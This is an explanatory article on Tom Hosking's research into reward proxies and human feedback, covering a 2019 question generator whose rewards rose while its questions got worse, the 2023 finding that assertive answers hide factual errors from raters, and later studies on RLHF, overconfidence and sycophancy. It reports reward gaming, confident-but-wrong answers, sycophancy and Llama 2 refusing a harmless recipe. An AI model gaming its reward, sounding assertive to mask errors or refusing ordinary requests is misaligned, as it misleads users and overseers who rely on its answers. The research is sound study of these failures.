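# Tom Hosking on Why Human Feedback Is Not a Gold Standard

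## Tom Hosking's research and the use of scores as stand-ins for quality

Tom Hosking is a natural language processing researcher at Cohere, a company that develops large language models. His best-known work concerns how people judge what these models write. Developers commonly pay people to rate a model's answers, then use the ratings to compare and train models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that factual errors have little effect on these overall ratings, and that people notice fewer of those errors when an answer sounds assertive. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Hosking had run into a related problem in 2019 while training a program to write questions, when the questions got worse even though their automatic scores went up.

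### Career

Before moving into research, Hosking worked as a quantitative trader and on language processing at several start-ups, according to the biography printed with Hosking (2024), *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, an article for the participant-recruitment company Prolific. He wrote an MSc dissertation at University College London under Sebastian Riedel, whom he credits with getting him "hooked on research". He then did a PhD at Edinburgh, with Mirella Lapata as main supervisor and Hao Tang as second. In his thesis, Hosking (2024), *Learning Weakly Structured Representations for Text-to-Text Generation*, he argues that systems for paraphrasing and summarising do better when their internal representations have some built-in structure.

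During his PhD, Hosking was a research intern at Cohere, where his co-authors Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo worked, and he later joined the company. He is one of the many authors of Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model for business use. Cohere built that model by training six specialist versions separately (for code, safety, mathematics and so on) and merging their parameters into a single model, first after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning. Hosking's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists him as an author of a paper on this kind of merging. In April 2026 he was still publishing with Cohere colleagues. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) treats the training of a language model as lossy compression, in which the model keeps only the information that serves its objective.

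### Ratings, reward models and training

Until recently most language systems did one job, such as deciding whether a review was positive or negative, and researchers could say in advance what a correct output looked like. Nobody can do that for a system that takes any request, so developers show people a request and an answer and ask how good the answer is. Hosking grants that asking people looks reasonable if models are meant to be useful to them.

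Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer is "About six minutes, a little more for a large egg." Another recommends twelve minutes and adds a paragraph on the chemistry of egg white. An annotator, a person paid to judge model outputs, might give the first answer 4 out of 5 and the second 2, or might just pick the first as better. Either result is a *preference score*, a single overall judgement of an answer's quality. Such scores are simple to collect and work for any request, but they leave out the annotator's reasons. The annotator could have given the second answer a 2 because they knew twelve minutes gives a hard yolk, or because they found the chemistry tedious.

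A preference score is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants but cannot measure directly. The developer wants to know whether the answer would help the person with the egg, but has only an annotator's opinion of the text.

Training on such opinions takes a great many of them, because the model keeps producing new answers that nobody has rated. Developers get round this with a *reward model*, a second model that they train to predict human preference scores and then use to score outputs during training. For Command A, Cohere had annotators rate two answers to each prompt and kept the pairs with different ratings. The company's reward model is of the Bradley–Terry type. It assigns every answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers gives a probability:

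P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two egg answers received scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that people prefer the first would be about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. Cohere first trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality samples that a group of existing reward models had relabelled. It then used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with labels based partly on the strength of human preferences. Most of the labels therefore came from other reward models and only indirectly from people.

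*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model imitating them, score highly. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When Cohere trains against a reward it uses the classic form of the objective, which maximises the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

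R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the reward. The KL term measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from a fixed reference model, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without a restraint like this, training can drift towards high-scoring outputs that read badly, and the 2019 study includes good examples.

### An early case: teaching a model to ask questions

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) used a much smaller kind of model than today's and trained it with rewards computed by software, without human ratings. The model received a document with one span marked as the answer and had to write a matching question. Given the sentence "this paper investigates rewards for question generation", with the last two words marked, a suitable output is "what is investigated in the paper?"

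A question-generation model is usually trained by teacher forcing, in which it is given the correct words so far and has to predict the next one. In use, however, it has to continue from its own words, and one bad choice leads to more, a problem called exposure bias. SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset commonly used for the task, made this worse because it has only one human-written question for each answer, so the model is never trained on other wordings that would have worked as well.

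Several groups had proposed fine-tuning, a second round of training, with a reward based on a score for the finished question. Xingdi Yuan and colleagues had done so in 2017, but had not asked people whether the questions improved. Hosking and Riedel used that group's model design and two of its rewards, added a third, and asked people to judge the questions.

One reward tested whether the question led to its answer. QANet, a question-answering system, received the document and the generated question, and the reward was the overlap between QANet's answer and the marked one. The measure of overlap, F1, combines precision P (the share of the returned words that belong to the right answer) with recall R (the share of the right answer's words that came back):

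F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the right answer is "john wesley and charles wesley" and QANet returns "john wesley", precision is 1, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.57.

For fluency, Hosking and Riedel used a separate language model, a small recurrent network that estimates how probable each word is given the words before it. From those probabilities one computes perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

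where N is the number of words. Predictable text has low perplexity, so the reward was perplexity with the sign reversed.

Hosking and Riedel's third reward, which was new, was the estimated probability that a question came from the human-written data rather than the generator. They trained a classifier, called a discriminator, to make this estimate. They kept the discriminator fixed in one version and, in the adversarial version, continued updating it as the generator changed.

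All three rewards fed the same fine-tuning procedure, a policy-gradient algorithm named REINFORCE. The generator produces a question y for an input x, and the reward source returns a score R. Subtracting the running mean μ of the rewards and dividing by their standard deviation σ puts the score on a common scale, and the generator's parameters θ then move in the direction

((R − μ) / σ) · ∇θ log pθ(y | x)

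The rule makes a question more probable if it scored above the running average and less probable if it scored below, whatever the reason for its score. Hosking and Riedel also kept training on the original objective, which pulls the generator back towards human questions, much as the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model near its starting point.

### Higher scores, worse questions

Models generally improved on whichever score Hosking and Riedel used as the reward. The table shows the changes relative to the model without fine-tuning, and the question each version wrote for one passage about the Methodist church. The marked answer was "john wesley and charles wesley", and the human-written question was "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church?"

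| Reward used in fine-tuning | Change in F1 | Change in perplexity (lower is better) | Question produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | "which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders?" |
| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | "according to the writings of the church 's founders", over and over |
| Question answering | +3.9 | +226 | "who in anglicans ?" |
| Question answering and language model | +2.0 | −16.3 | "who are the writings of the church 's founders?" |
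| Fixed discriminator | −2.1 | −9.4 | "who founded the church 's founders?" |
| Adversarial discriminator | −2.5 | −1.0 | "who were two western methodist practices ?" |
| All three, adversarial version | +1.3 | −6.2 | "who are the anglicans of the church?" |

"Who in anglicans ?" is hardly English, but it does what the model was rewarded for. In the passage, the word "anglicans" stands in brackets directly after the Wesleys' names, so the question points QANet to the right spot. The same model's perplexity, however, got worse by 226. The looping phrase, by contrast, improves perplexity without forming a question. Perplexity is an average over words, and a phrase that has just occurred is easy to predict again, so repeating it brings the average down.

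An obvious remedy is to train on both rewards, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The jointly trained model gained on F1 and had a better perplexity than the model trained on perplexity alone, which Hosking and Riedel suspect is because the question-answering reward made training more stable. Someone judging by those two automatic scores alone would have chosen it over the original model.

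Human raters gave the questions lower scores after the model was trained on the two rewards together. Three workers scored 300 generated questions from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), once for fluency and once for relevance to the document and answer. The original model averaged 3.34 for fluency and 3.12 for relevance, and the model trained on both rewards averaged 3.05 and 2.75. Human-written questions averaged 4.67 and 4.72, so the extra training widened the gap by more than a fifth on both scales. Adding the adversarial discriminator gave 2.89 and 2.82. Hosking and Riedel conclude that the discriminator never learned a useful distinction between real and generated questions, and that training on it mostly added noise.

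There were only three raters, and the paper does not report how well they agreed or how much the scores varied, so a drop of 0.3 on a five-point scale calls for some caution. But both fine-tuned models scored lower on both scales, and even a small drop supports the case against the rewards, because it means the ratings did not rise when the rewards did.

### Why a high score does not mean a good question

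Across all the rated questions, the correlation between QANet's F1 and human relevance ratings was 0.439, and the correlation between the language model's score and human fluency ratings was 0.355. Squaring these shows that a straight-line fit would account for about 19% of the variation in relevance ratings and 13% of the variation in fluency ratings. Hosking and Riedel found that a low automatic score was a good sign that people would give a question the lowest rating, but the scores were of little use for predicting ratings among the better questions.

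The lopsidedness arises because the rewards measure whether a question leads a competent system to its answer and whether its words are fairly predictable. Good questions generally meet both conditions, so they tend to score high, but many strings that are not good questions also meet them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a generator writes 100 questions, 40 of them good, and that 38 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones score high. About four in five high-scoring questions are good, so the score seems like a decent proxy. If the generator is then trained to raise the score, it can do so by writing more good questions or more of the bad ones that score high, and the update rule rewards both equally. If the bad kind is easier to produce, the share of high-scoring questions that are good will fall, even though the scorer hasn't changed. How well a proxy tracks quality on ordinary outputs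 is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work as a training target.

Because the scores were reliable at the low end of the scale, Hosking and Riedel suggested still using them to filter or rerank a large set of generated questions. This keeps the generator from adapting to the scorer's weaknesses. They also thought the exploits might be useful as adversarial examples for training question-answering systems.

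Hosking and Riedel's claim that the rewards do not correspond to "true question quality" rests on human ratings, because they used the workers' average rating as the measure of true quality. That was an ordinary assumption in 2019, and it is a safe one for a string like "who in anglicans ?". By 2023 developers were also training models on human ratings, using them as rewards the way the earlier study had used F1 and perplexity. Hosking and colleagues accordingly described preference scores as "a proxy for the true (unknown) utility objective" and set out to test them as one. In his thesis, which cites the 2023 results, Hosking still calls human evaluation the best way of measuring how well a model performs. But because the new study was testing overall ratings, the researchers could not use them to measure quality as the 2019 study had. They had to break quality down into separate faults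 and have other people look for each of them.

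## What quality ratings leave out and how assertive answers hide errors

Hosking and colleagues listed ten *error types*, faults that an answer to any request should avoid, and had one group of annotators mark whether each answer contained each fault. A separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. If raters take a fault into account, answers with that fault should score lower.

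### Ten kinds of error

The last column gives the share of outputs that annotators marked, averaged over the sources of text in the experiment.

| Error type | What annotators looked for | Outputs marked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Unsafe or offensive content | 0.3% |
| Scope | Acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't | 0.7% |
| Fluency | Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% |
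| Contradiction | An answer at odds with itself | 1.6% |
| Refusal | Declining a reasonable request | 1.9% |
| Formatting | Ignoring the requested format or length | 2.6% |
| Repetition | Repeated items or phrases | 2.8% |
| Relevance | Off-topic material | 5.2% |
| Inconsistency | Misstating information given in the request | 5.7% |
| Factuality | A false statement, whatever the request said | 6.0% |

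Factuality and inconsistency are easy to mix up. If a news article gives the wrong date for an election and a summary repeats it, the summary contains a factuality error but is consistent with the article. If the summary corrects the date without noting the change, it is factual but inconsistent with the article.

The requests came from three datasets: news articles to summarise, product specifications to turn into descriptions, and "how to" questions from WikiHow. Four models wrote answers (MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct, and Cohere's Command 6B and 52B). The datasets' human-written reference texts were a fifth source, bringing the total to 900 outputs. Crowdworkers saw two answers at a time, and each answer appeared in four pairs, so it received four judgements. Hosking and colleagues averaged the ratings and took the majority verdict on errors, counting a two–two tie as half an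 error.

They then predicted the ratings from the errors with a Lasso regression. The model assumes that an answer starts from a base score b and loses a fixed amount wⱼ for each error type j that it contains. In its usual form, the Lasso picks the values that minimise

(1/2n) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − b + Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ)² + α · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where n is the number of answers, sᵢ is the rating of answer i, and eᵢⱼ is 1 if that answer has error j and 0 if not. The first part measures how badly the model predicts the ratings. The second is a penalty on large weights, which sets a weight to exactly zero if the error type adds too little to the prediction. Hosking and colleagues used α = 0.01.

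Six of the ten error types received some weight. Refusal had by far the most, while factuality and inconsistency had much less. Hosking finds the refusal result understandable, since it is annoying to ask for a banana cake recipe and be told that the assistant can't help. However, that weight is based on only about 17 refusals among the 900 outputs. The ranking held up when the researchers refitted the model leaving out each error type in turn.

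The zero weights are weak evidence that those errors don't affect ratings. The penalty lowers each weight by roughly α / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs with the error, so an error that occurs in 1% of outputs has to lower the rating by about a full point before it gets any weight. Harmfulness, scope and fluency errors were about that rare, and Hosking and colleagues expect harmfulness and fluency to matter to people in general. By the same formula, the penalty lowered the weight for refusal by about half a point and the weight for factuality by less than 0.2, so it can't explain why refusal ranked higher.

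### Did raters forgive false statements or miss them?

The low weight for factuality might mean that raters don't much mind false statements. It could also mean that people didn't notice them, and there is good reason to doubt the error labels.

Some of that doubt comes from an attention check. In certain pairs, the same model wrote both answers, but one of them, the *distractor*, answered a different request. For example, a description of a kettle might appear under a question about gin. Annotators rated the distractor lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. They correctly marked it as less relevant and less consistent with the request. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the request and the instructions had told them to pass information that was correct but irrelevant. Hosking and colleagues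 suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their specific judgements.

Annotators also disagreed most about factuality. On Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factuality. The paper describes these scores as good, but AC1 tends to be high when most of the answers are "no". Annotators who each marked a random 16% of outputs for factual errors would also score about 0.64, and majority votes among four of them would mark between 6% and 7% of outputs, close to the 6.0% in the table. The real labels were probably not random, since they helped predict the ratings, but the agreement score doesn't rule out a lot of noise.

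Noise of this kind shrinks a regression weight, and wrong marks shrink it much more than missed errors do. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a false statement, each false statement lowers a score by one point, and annotators mark six answers as containing one. If all six marks are right, the marked answers lose a full point and the other 94, which include 14 missed errors, lose 0.15 on average. The estimated weight is then 0.85, close to the true value of 1. If three of the six marks are wrong, the marked answers lose only 0.5 on average, the rest lose 0.18, and the estimated weight falls to 0.32.

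Later annotation studies found that human annotators often mark errors incorrectly and miss others. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked a sample of 108 error annotations from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task, and judged only 45.3% of them correct. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), which concerns text that misstates its source, a second pass with help from a language model added 284 errors to the 1,121 that human annotators had already marked.

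So false statements may lower the overall score more than the regression suggests. But the score would be a good guide to truth only if the raters noticed and penalized false statements that the error-checkers missed, which is unlikely. The checkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and earned 60p for each pair of answers. The raters had no instructions to look facts up and earned 30p. With median pay above £13 an hour, a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half reading a request and two answers and scoring both. A developer can't use the raters' scores to tell which answers are true, whether the raters overlook false statements or forgive them.

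After looking for errors, the checkers also gave each answer an overall score. For almost every error type, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did, which gives a little more support to the idea that raters missed errors. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect. People may mark answers down for faults once they have seen them, or the checklist may have taught the checkers which faults were supposed to count.

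### Changing how an answer sounds

If annotators judge truth partly by impression, the tone of an answer might affect how many errors they find. Tone would then be a *confounder*, a property that shifts a judgement about something else. Hosking and colleagues tested language complexity and *assertiveness* as possible confounders. Assertiveness is how confident and persuasive an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right.

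They varied both with a *preamble*, a hidden instruction placed before the user's request to set the model's style. In one preamble they told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and in another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". In a third they asked for short, simple words, as if for a child, and in a fourth for long words and technical terms. With a baseline that had no preamble, this gave 1,500 outputs. They used the same four models as before and replaced the reference texts with outputs from Llama 2 13B Chat.

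Separate groups again marked errors and gave overall scores, and a third group confirmed that the preambles had changed the style as intended. Because a preamble might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the authors checked 300 outputs themselves. Hosking writes that the authors are "of course also human" but had a stake in the study and took the time to check carefully. The paper uses this *expert annotation* as its estimate of the true error rate. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each error, excluding refusals.

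| Preamble | Factuality, crowd | Factuality, experts | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low assertiveness | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| High assertiveness | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Low complexity | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| High complexity | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

As answers became more assertive, the crowd found fewer factual errors but the experts found more. A developer who relied on the crowd would pick the assertive version as the most accurate of the three, although the experts found false statements in about a quarter of its answers. Inconsistency errors followed the same pattern.

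The crowd marked factual errors at 57% of the experts' rate for cautious answers and 9% for assertive ones. These percentages don't measure the share of real errors the crowd caught, because some of its marks will have been false alarms, and a hedging tone may itself make annotators suspicious. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo released the individual ratings in the study's public repository, *human-feedback-paper*, so other researchers could compare the two groups answer by answer.

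Unlike assertiveness, complexity didn't make the crowd annotators miss more factual errors. They marked errors in simple and complex answers at nearly the same rate, and the experts found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

### How strong is the assertiveness result?

The expert percentages rest on small samples, consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The following rough calculation is not in the paper. The gap between crowd and experts is 5.4 points for cautious answers and 22.3 for assertive ones, a difference of 16.9 points. The standard error of that difference, the typical size of chance variation, is about 7.7 points, the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n for the four rates involved. This assumes that the answers are independent and that the crowd's rates cover all the outputs that weren't refusals. The difference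 is then about 2.2 standard errors, just past the conventional threshold of two. Between baseline and assertive answers the gap grows by only 6.2 points, or about 0.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. For inconsistency, the gaps for cautious and assertive answers differ by only about 1.4 standard errors.

Most of the statistical support therefore comes from the cautious answers, which are the hardest to interpret. The cautious preamble raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with or without the refusals, but the remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims. For example, Command 52B normally produced a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. With the cautious preamble, it produced a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and a brief description of how to make regular gin. Someone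 checking these two answers for errors would be checking different content as well as a different tone.

Majority voting also widens the gap. If each of four annotators has a 20% chance of marking a given error, the vote records it only about 10% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote records it about 35% of the time, so voting also exaggerates differences between conditions. The experts' percentages match whole-number counts, which suggests that each answer received a single verdict, without a vote.

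The experts had proposed the hypothesis themselves, and they could tell how assertive an answer was while checking it. If they looked harder for errors in assertive answers, that alone would widen the gap. "Human Feedback Is Not a Gold Standard" concedes that their annotations are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings".

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers marked fewer errors in answers that other people had rated as more assertive, with or without a preamble. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between preambles. The rating question asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is right.

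### What later studies found

All these models date from 2023, and newer ones make different mistakes. But the finding about tone concerns the people who check the answers, and researchers can test them more cleanly by changing only the words that express confidence. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 crowdworkers in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person read one model-written explanation of a moral verdict about an image and a short scenario. Some explanations were sound, and others contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail that the researchers had planted. The researchers set the tone by swapping in words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "clear".

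Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The drop from neutral to confident was statistically significant, whereas the 2023 experiment was too small to settle that comparison. These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, since participants detected nearly 60% of the planted errors on average. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. Tone barely affected how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Moral verdicts also differ considerably from product descriptions, but the result supports the main claim without the change in content that the cautious preamble caused.

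Whether emphasis or the lack of a hedge does more to make people less wary is less clear. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard trivia questions with the opening words of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied too much on emphatic answers in all five languages studied. They relied less on hedged ones, though they were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, which suggests that removing hedges is enough to make people less wary. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, however, most of the change came from adding emphasis.

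People prefer confident answers in some settings but not in others. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven preference datasets. They then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset for training assistants, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 percentage points. In PRISM, where people discussed topics such as abortion and religion, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points. Among users of LMArena, a site where people compare models, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, although many of the refused requests were toxic. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results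 show which tone people prefer but not how they weigh tone against truth.

Citations raise a similar problem because they suggest reliability but take effort to check. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, users favoured answers with more citations almost regardless of whether the citations supported the claims. The estimated effect was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Users of *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to questions about scientific literature, did prefer citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Readers can see that kind of mismatch on the page, as they can a refusal, but they usually have to look up a claim to find out that it's false.

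Other surface features have mixed effects. Annotators in the 2023 study liked longer answers until repetition became a problem. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, including length, jargon, vagueness and flattery, and collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average, with a mean correlation of −0.12 between feature and preference. The correlation for a strong reward model was +0.36, so a model built to imitate human ratings can give higher scores for features that people, on average, dislike.

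## Whether training on human ratings rewards assertiveness over correctness

If people rate confident answers highly and check them badly, a model trained on their ratings might come to sound more confident without getting more right. Hosking and colleagues make this argument in the last part of their paper. It has three premises:

- Raters give assertive answers higher scores.
- People miss more errors in assertive answers, so a false statement costs such an answer little.
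- Training increases whatever earns a high score.

If all three premises hold, training on ratings may raise assertiveness faster than correctness. Hosking and colleagues measured how raters score assertive answers and how many errors annotators miss in them. They inferred the effect of training from how RLHF works. The looping phrases from the 2019 question generator show how literally a model can optimize its reward. Their only evidence for the conclusion itself was a comparison of finished models, which they call "preliminary evidence".

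### Do raters reward assertiveness itself?

Ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68 and with ratings of complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell the direction of the influence. People may like an answer because it sounds sure, or a good answer may seem assertive to them.

The preambles provide a little evidence, because the researchers used them to change the tone deliberately. Raters scored the assertive versions slightly above the baseline and the cautious versions lowest. But the cautious versions also included many more refusals, which lower ratings sharply.

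In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same preference in four datasets used to train an open reward model. They counted expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and uncertainty ("maybe") in the answers that annotators had chosen and rejected. The rejected answers contained slightly more expressions of certainty (2.95% against 2.72%) and also more expressions of uncertainty (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts less often than either plain or emphatic ones. They seem to dislike hedging without particularly liking emphasis, which would push a model towards plain statements.

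### How a preference becomes a habit

Some of the uncertainty about cause matters less than it seems. With the RLHF objective given earlier, the ideal trained model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β), up to a constant. If training moves the model only a little, the share of answers with some yes-or-no feature changes by about

p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀) / β

where p is the feature's share before training, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards of answers with and without it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition of this kind for answers that agree with the user's beliefs. The algebra is the same for assertive answers or correct ones.

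In an invented example, half of a model's answers are assertive and 70% are correct. Assertive answers earn 0.4 more reward than the rest, correct answers earn 0.2 more than incorrect ones, and β is 2. Training then raises the assertive share by about 5 percentage points and the correct share by about 2. When raters miss errors, the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers shrinks, and so does the gain in correctness.

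The formula doesn't depend on why assertive answers score higher. Even if they score higher only because they tend to be better, training still makes the model more assertive, though it also improves the answers. The correlation of 0.68 doesn't provide the formula's missing numbers, because it pools answers from five models, several styles and many requests, whereas the formula concerns the different answers one model might give to the same request.

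### Llama 2 and Command

Hosking and colleagues looked for an effect of training by plotting average quality against average assertiveness for each model and preamble. Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same rated quality. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, which Hosking and colleagues suggest may have increased the model's assertiveness more than its quality.

One of the requests was for a sloe gin recipe:

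| Preamble | Command 52B | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Calls it "delicious and easy-to-make" and gives a recipe | Warns that making it may be illegal or harmful and suggests alternatives |
| Low assertiveness | Professes little knowledge and describes regular gin | Worries about encouraging "harmful or illegal activities" and suggests a licensed distiller |
| High assertiveness | Opens with "Sure!" and gives a recipe | Opens with "Ah, sloe gin!", praises the "exquisite liquor" and starts a recipe |

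Hosking and his coauthors use the example to show that Llama 2's style changes much more between preambles than Command's. They suspect that RLHF led Llama 2 to put apparent compliance with the prompt above real usefulness. But without a preamble, Llama 2 is more timid than Command, so the example doesn't show RLHF making a model assertive by default. It also shows how little tone reveals about accuracy. Command's ordinary recipe wrongly describes sloes as "prune plums", while Llama 2's gushing version correctly mentions the blackthorn.

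The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Llama 2 and Command also differ in base model, size (13 billion parameters against 52 billion) and prompt template. Llama 2 also had instructions in its system prompt to be safe and to avoid "dangerous, or illegal content", which could explain the warnings about gin. One table labels Command "No RLHF", but according to the text Cohere had fine-tuned it on preference scores, so the comparison is between two ways of training on human preferences.

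There is also a simpler explanation for Llama 2's position on the plot. Annotators marked 19.8% of its answers as containing irrelevant material, compared with 3.2% for Command 52B, and 9.7% as refusals, compared with 4.7%. Its average quality rating was also lower, at 3.52 compared with 3.72. Irrelevant material lowers an answer's quality whatever its tone, which makes the answer look too assertive for its quality on the plot. Because the plot shows rated quality, even an unconfounded result would not show how correctness changed.

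Two of the three authors worked at Cohere, which makes Command, and the comparison favours Command. But the authors say the training details aren't directly comparable, and they ask for a more targeted test using equivalent base models.

### The case for humble models

Hosking and colleagues call a model "humble" if people rate its answers high for quality and low for assertiveness. Command 52B came closest to fitting this description. Hosking and colleagues think humble models are preferable to "confidently wrong" ones. In his article for Prolific, Hosking describes the choice as between "useful and cautious" and "overconfident and wrong".

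Put that way, the choice is easy, because one model is useful and the other is wrong. It is harder when two models are right equally often. A humble tone then has the advantage of making readers more likely to check the answers, but if the model hedges everything, they will also waste time checking correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested this trade-off with a trivia game. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI agent's answer and could either rely on it, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look up the answer for no points. When the agent sounded sure only of its correct answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when confidence was again a reliable guide, this group made the right decision only 86% of the time. A third group, which saw five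 hedged correct answers instead, made the right decision in 98% of the later rounds.

The results give some support to Hosking's preference, since misplaced confidence did more lasting damage than misplaced caution, but each group had only 25 participants. Participants also did best when the agent's confidence matched its accuracy, and constant caution would have given them no reason to rely on any answer.

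### Assertiveness, overconfidence and sycophancy

Later studies often measure *overconfidence* or *sycophancy*, which are close to assertiveness but not the same. Overconfidence means expressing more confidence than the model's accuracy justifies, and sycophancy means going along with what the user believes or wants to hear.

Assertiveness is different from overconfidence and sycophancy. "Six minutes, no question" is an assertive answer to how long to soft-boil an egg, but it isn't overconfident if answers given that firmly are nearly always right. A model that calmly reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident without being assertive. Telling someone who favors twelve minutes "You may well be right" is sycophantic but hesitant.

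Recent models tend to show overconfidence by leaving out hedges rather than by sounding emphatic. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models factual questions and coded how certain the answers sounded. Of the wrong answers, 24.7% contained a hedge, only 2.1% were assertive, and the remaining 73.2% fell into a middle category that included plain statements. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedges. The study also didn't test versions of the models from before preference training, so it can't show what caused the lack of hedging.

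### Do reward models favour confidence?

Hosking's article leaves open what happens when developers train a reward model to predict biased ratings and then train a language model on its predictions. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical existing answers, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to the end of one copy and a score from 0 to 3 to the end of the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as worse.

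Since the two copies were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the reward models were biased. It is less clear that the bias came from people, because preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores and the reward models had to extrapolate from other text.

Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary phrases for opening an answer on the open reward model trained on the datasets they had examined. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The low score for hedged openings matches the annotators' dislike of hedging. But the openings were fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, so the model may score complete answers differently.

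### Models before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues also came closest to the test Hosking and colleagues had asked for. They compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after RLHF, using questions that asked the models to express their certainty. The base and instruction-tuned versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. The later version of Llama 2 had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the effects of the two stages. Their study is still much better evidence than the comparison of Llama 2 with Command that preference training makes models sound more certain.

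Leng and colleagues report mixed results on the separate question of whether RLHF makes models more confident than their accuracy warrants. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer and computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, the error was lower after RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it rose in five of six comparisons when the model answered directly, by less than two points each time.

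If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence. The table shows this calculation, in percentages, for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned step by step.

| Test | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after | Implied confidence before | Implied confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.8 | 73.9 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
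| SciQ (science) | 85.6 | 87.9 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.0 | 73.6 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7 | 41.1 | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| Object counting | 54.0 | 63.4 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
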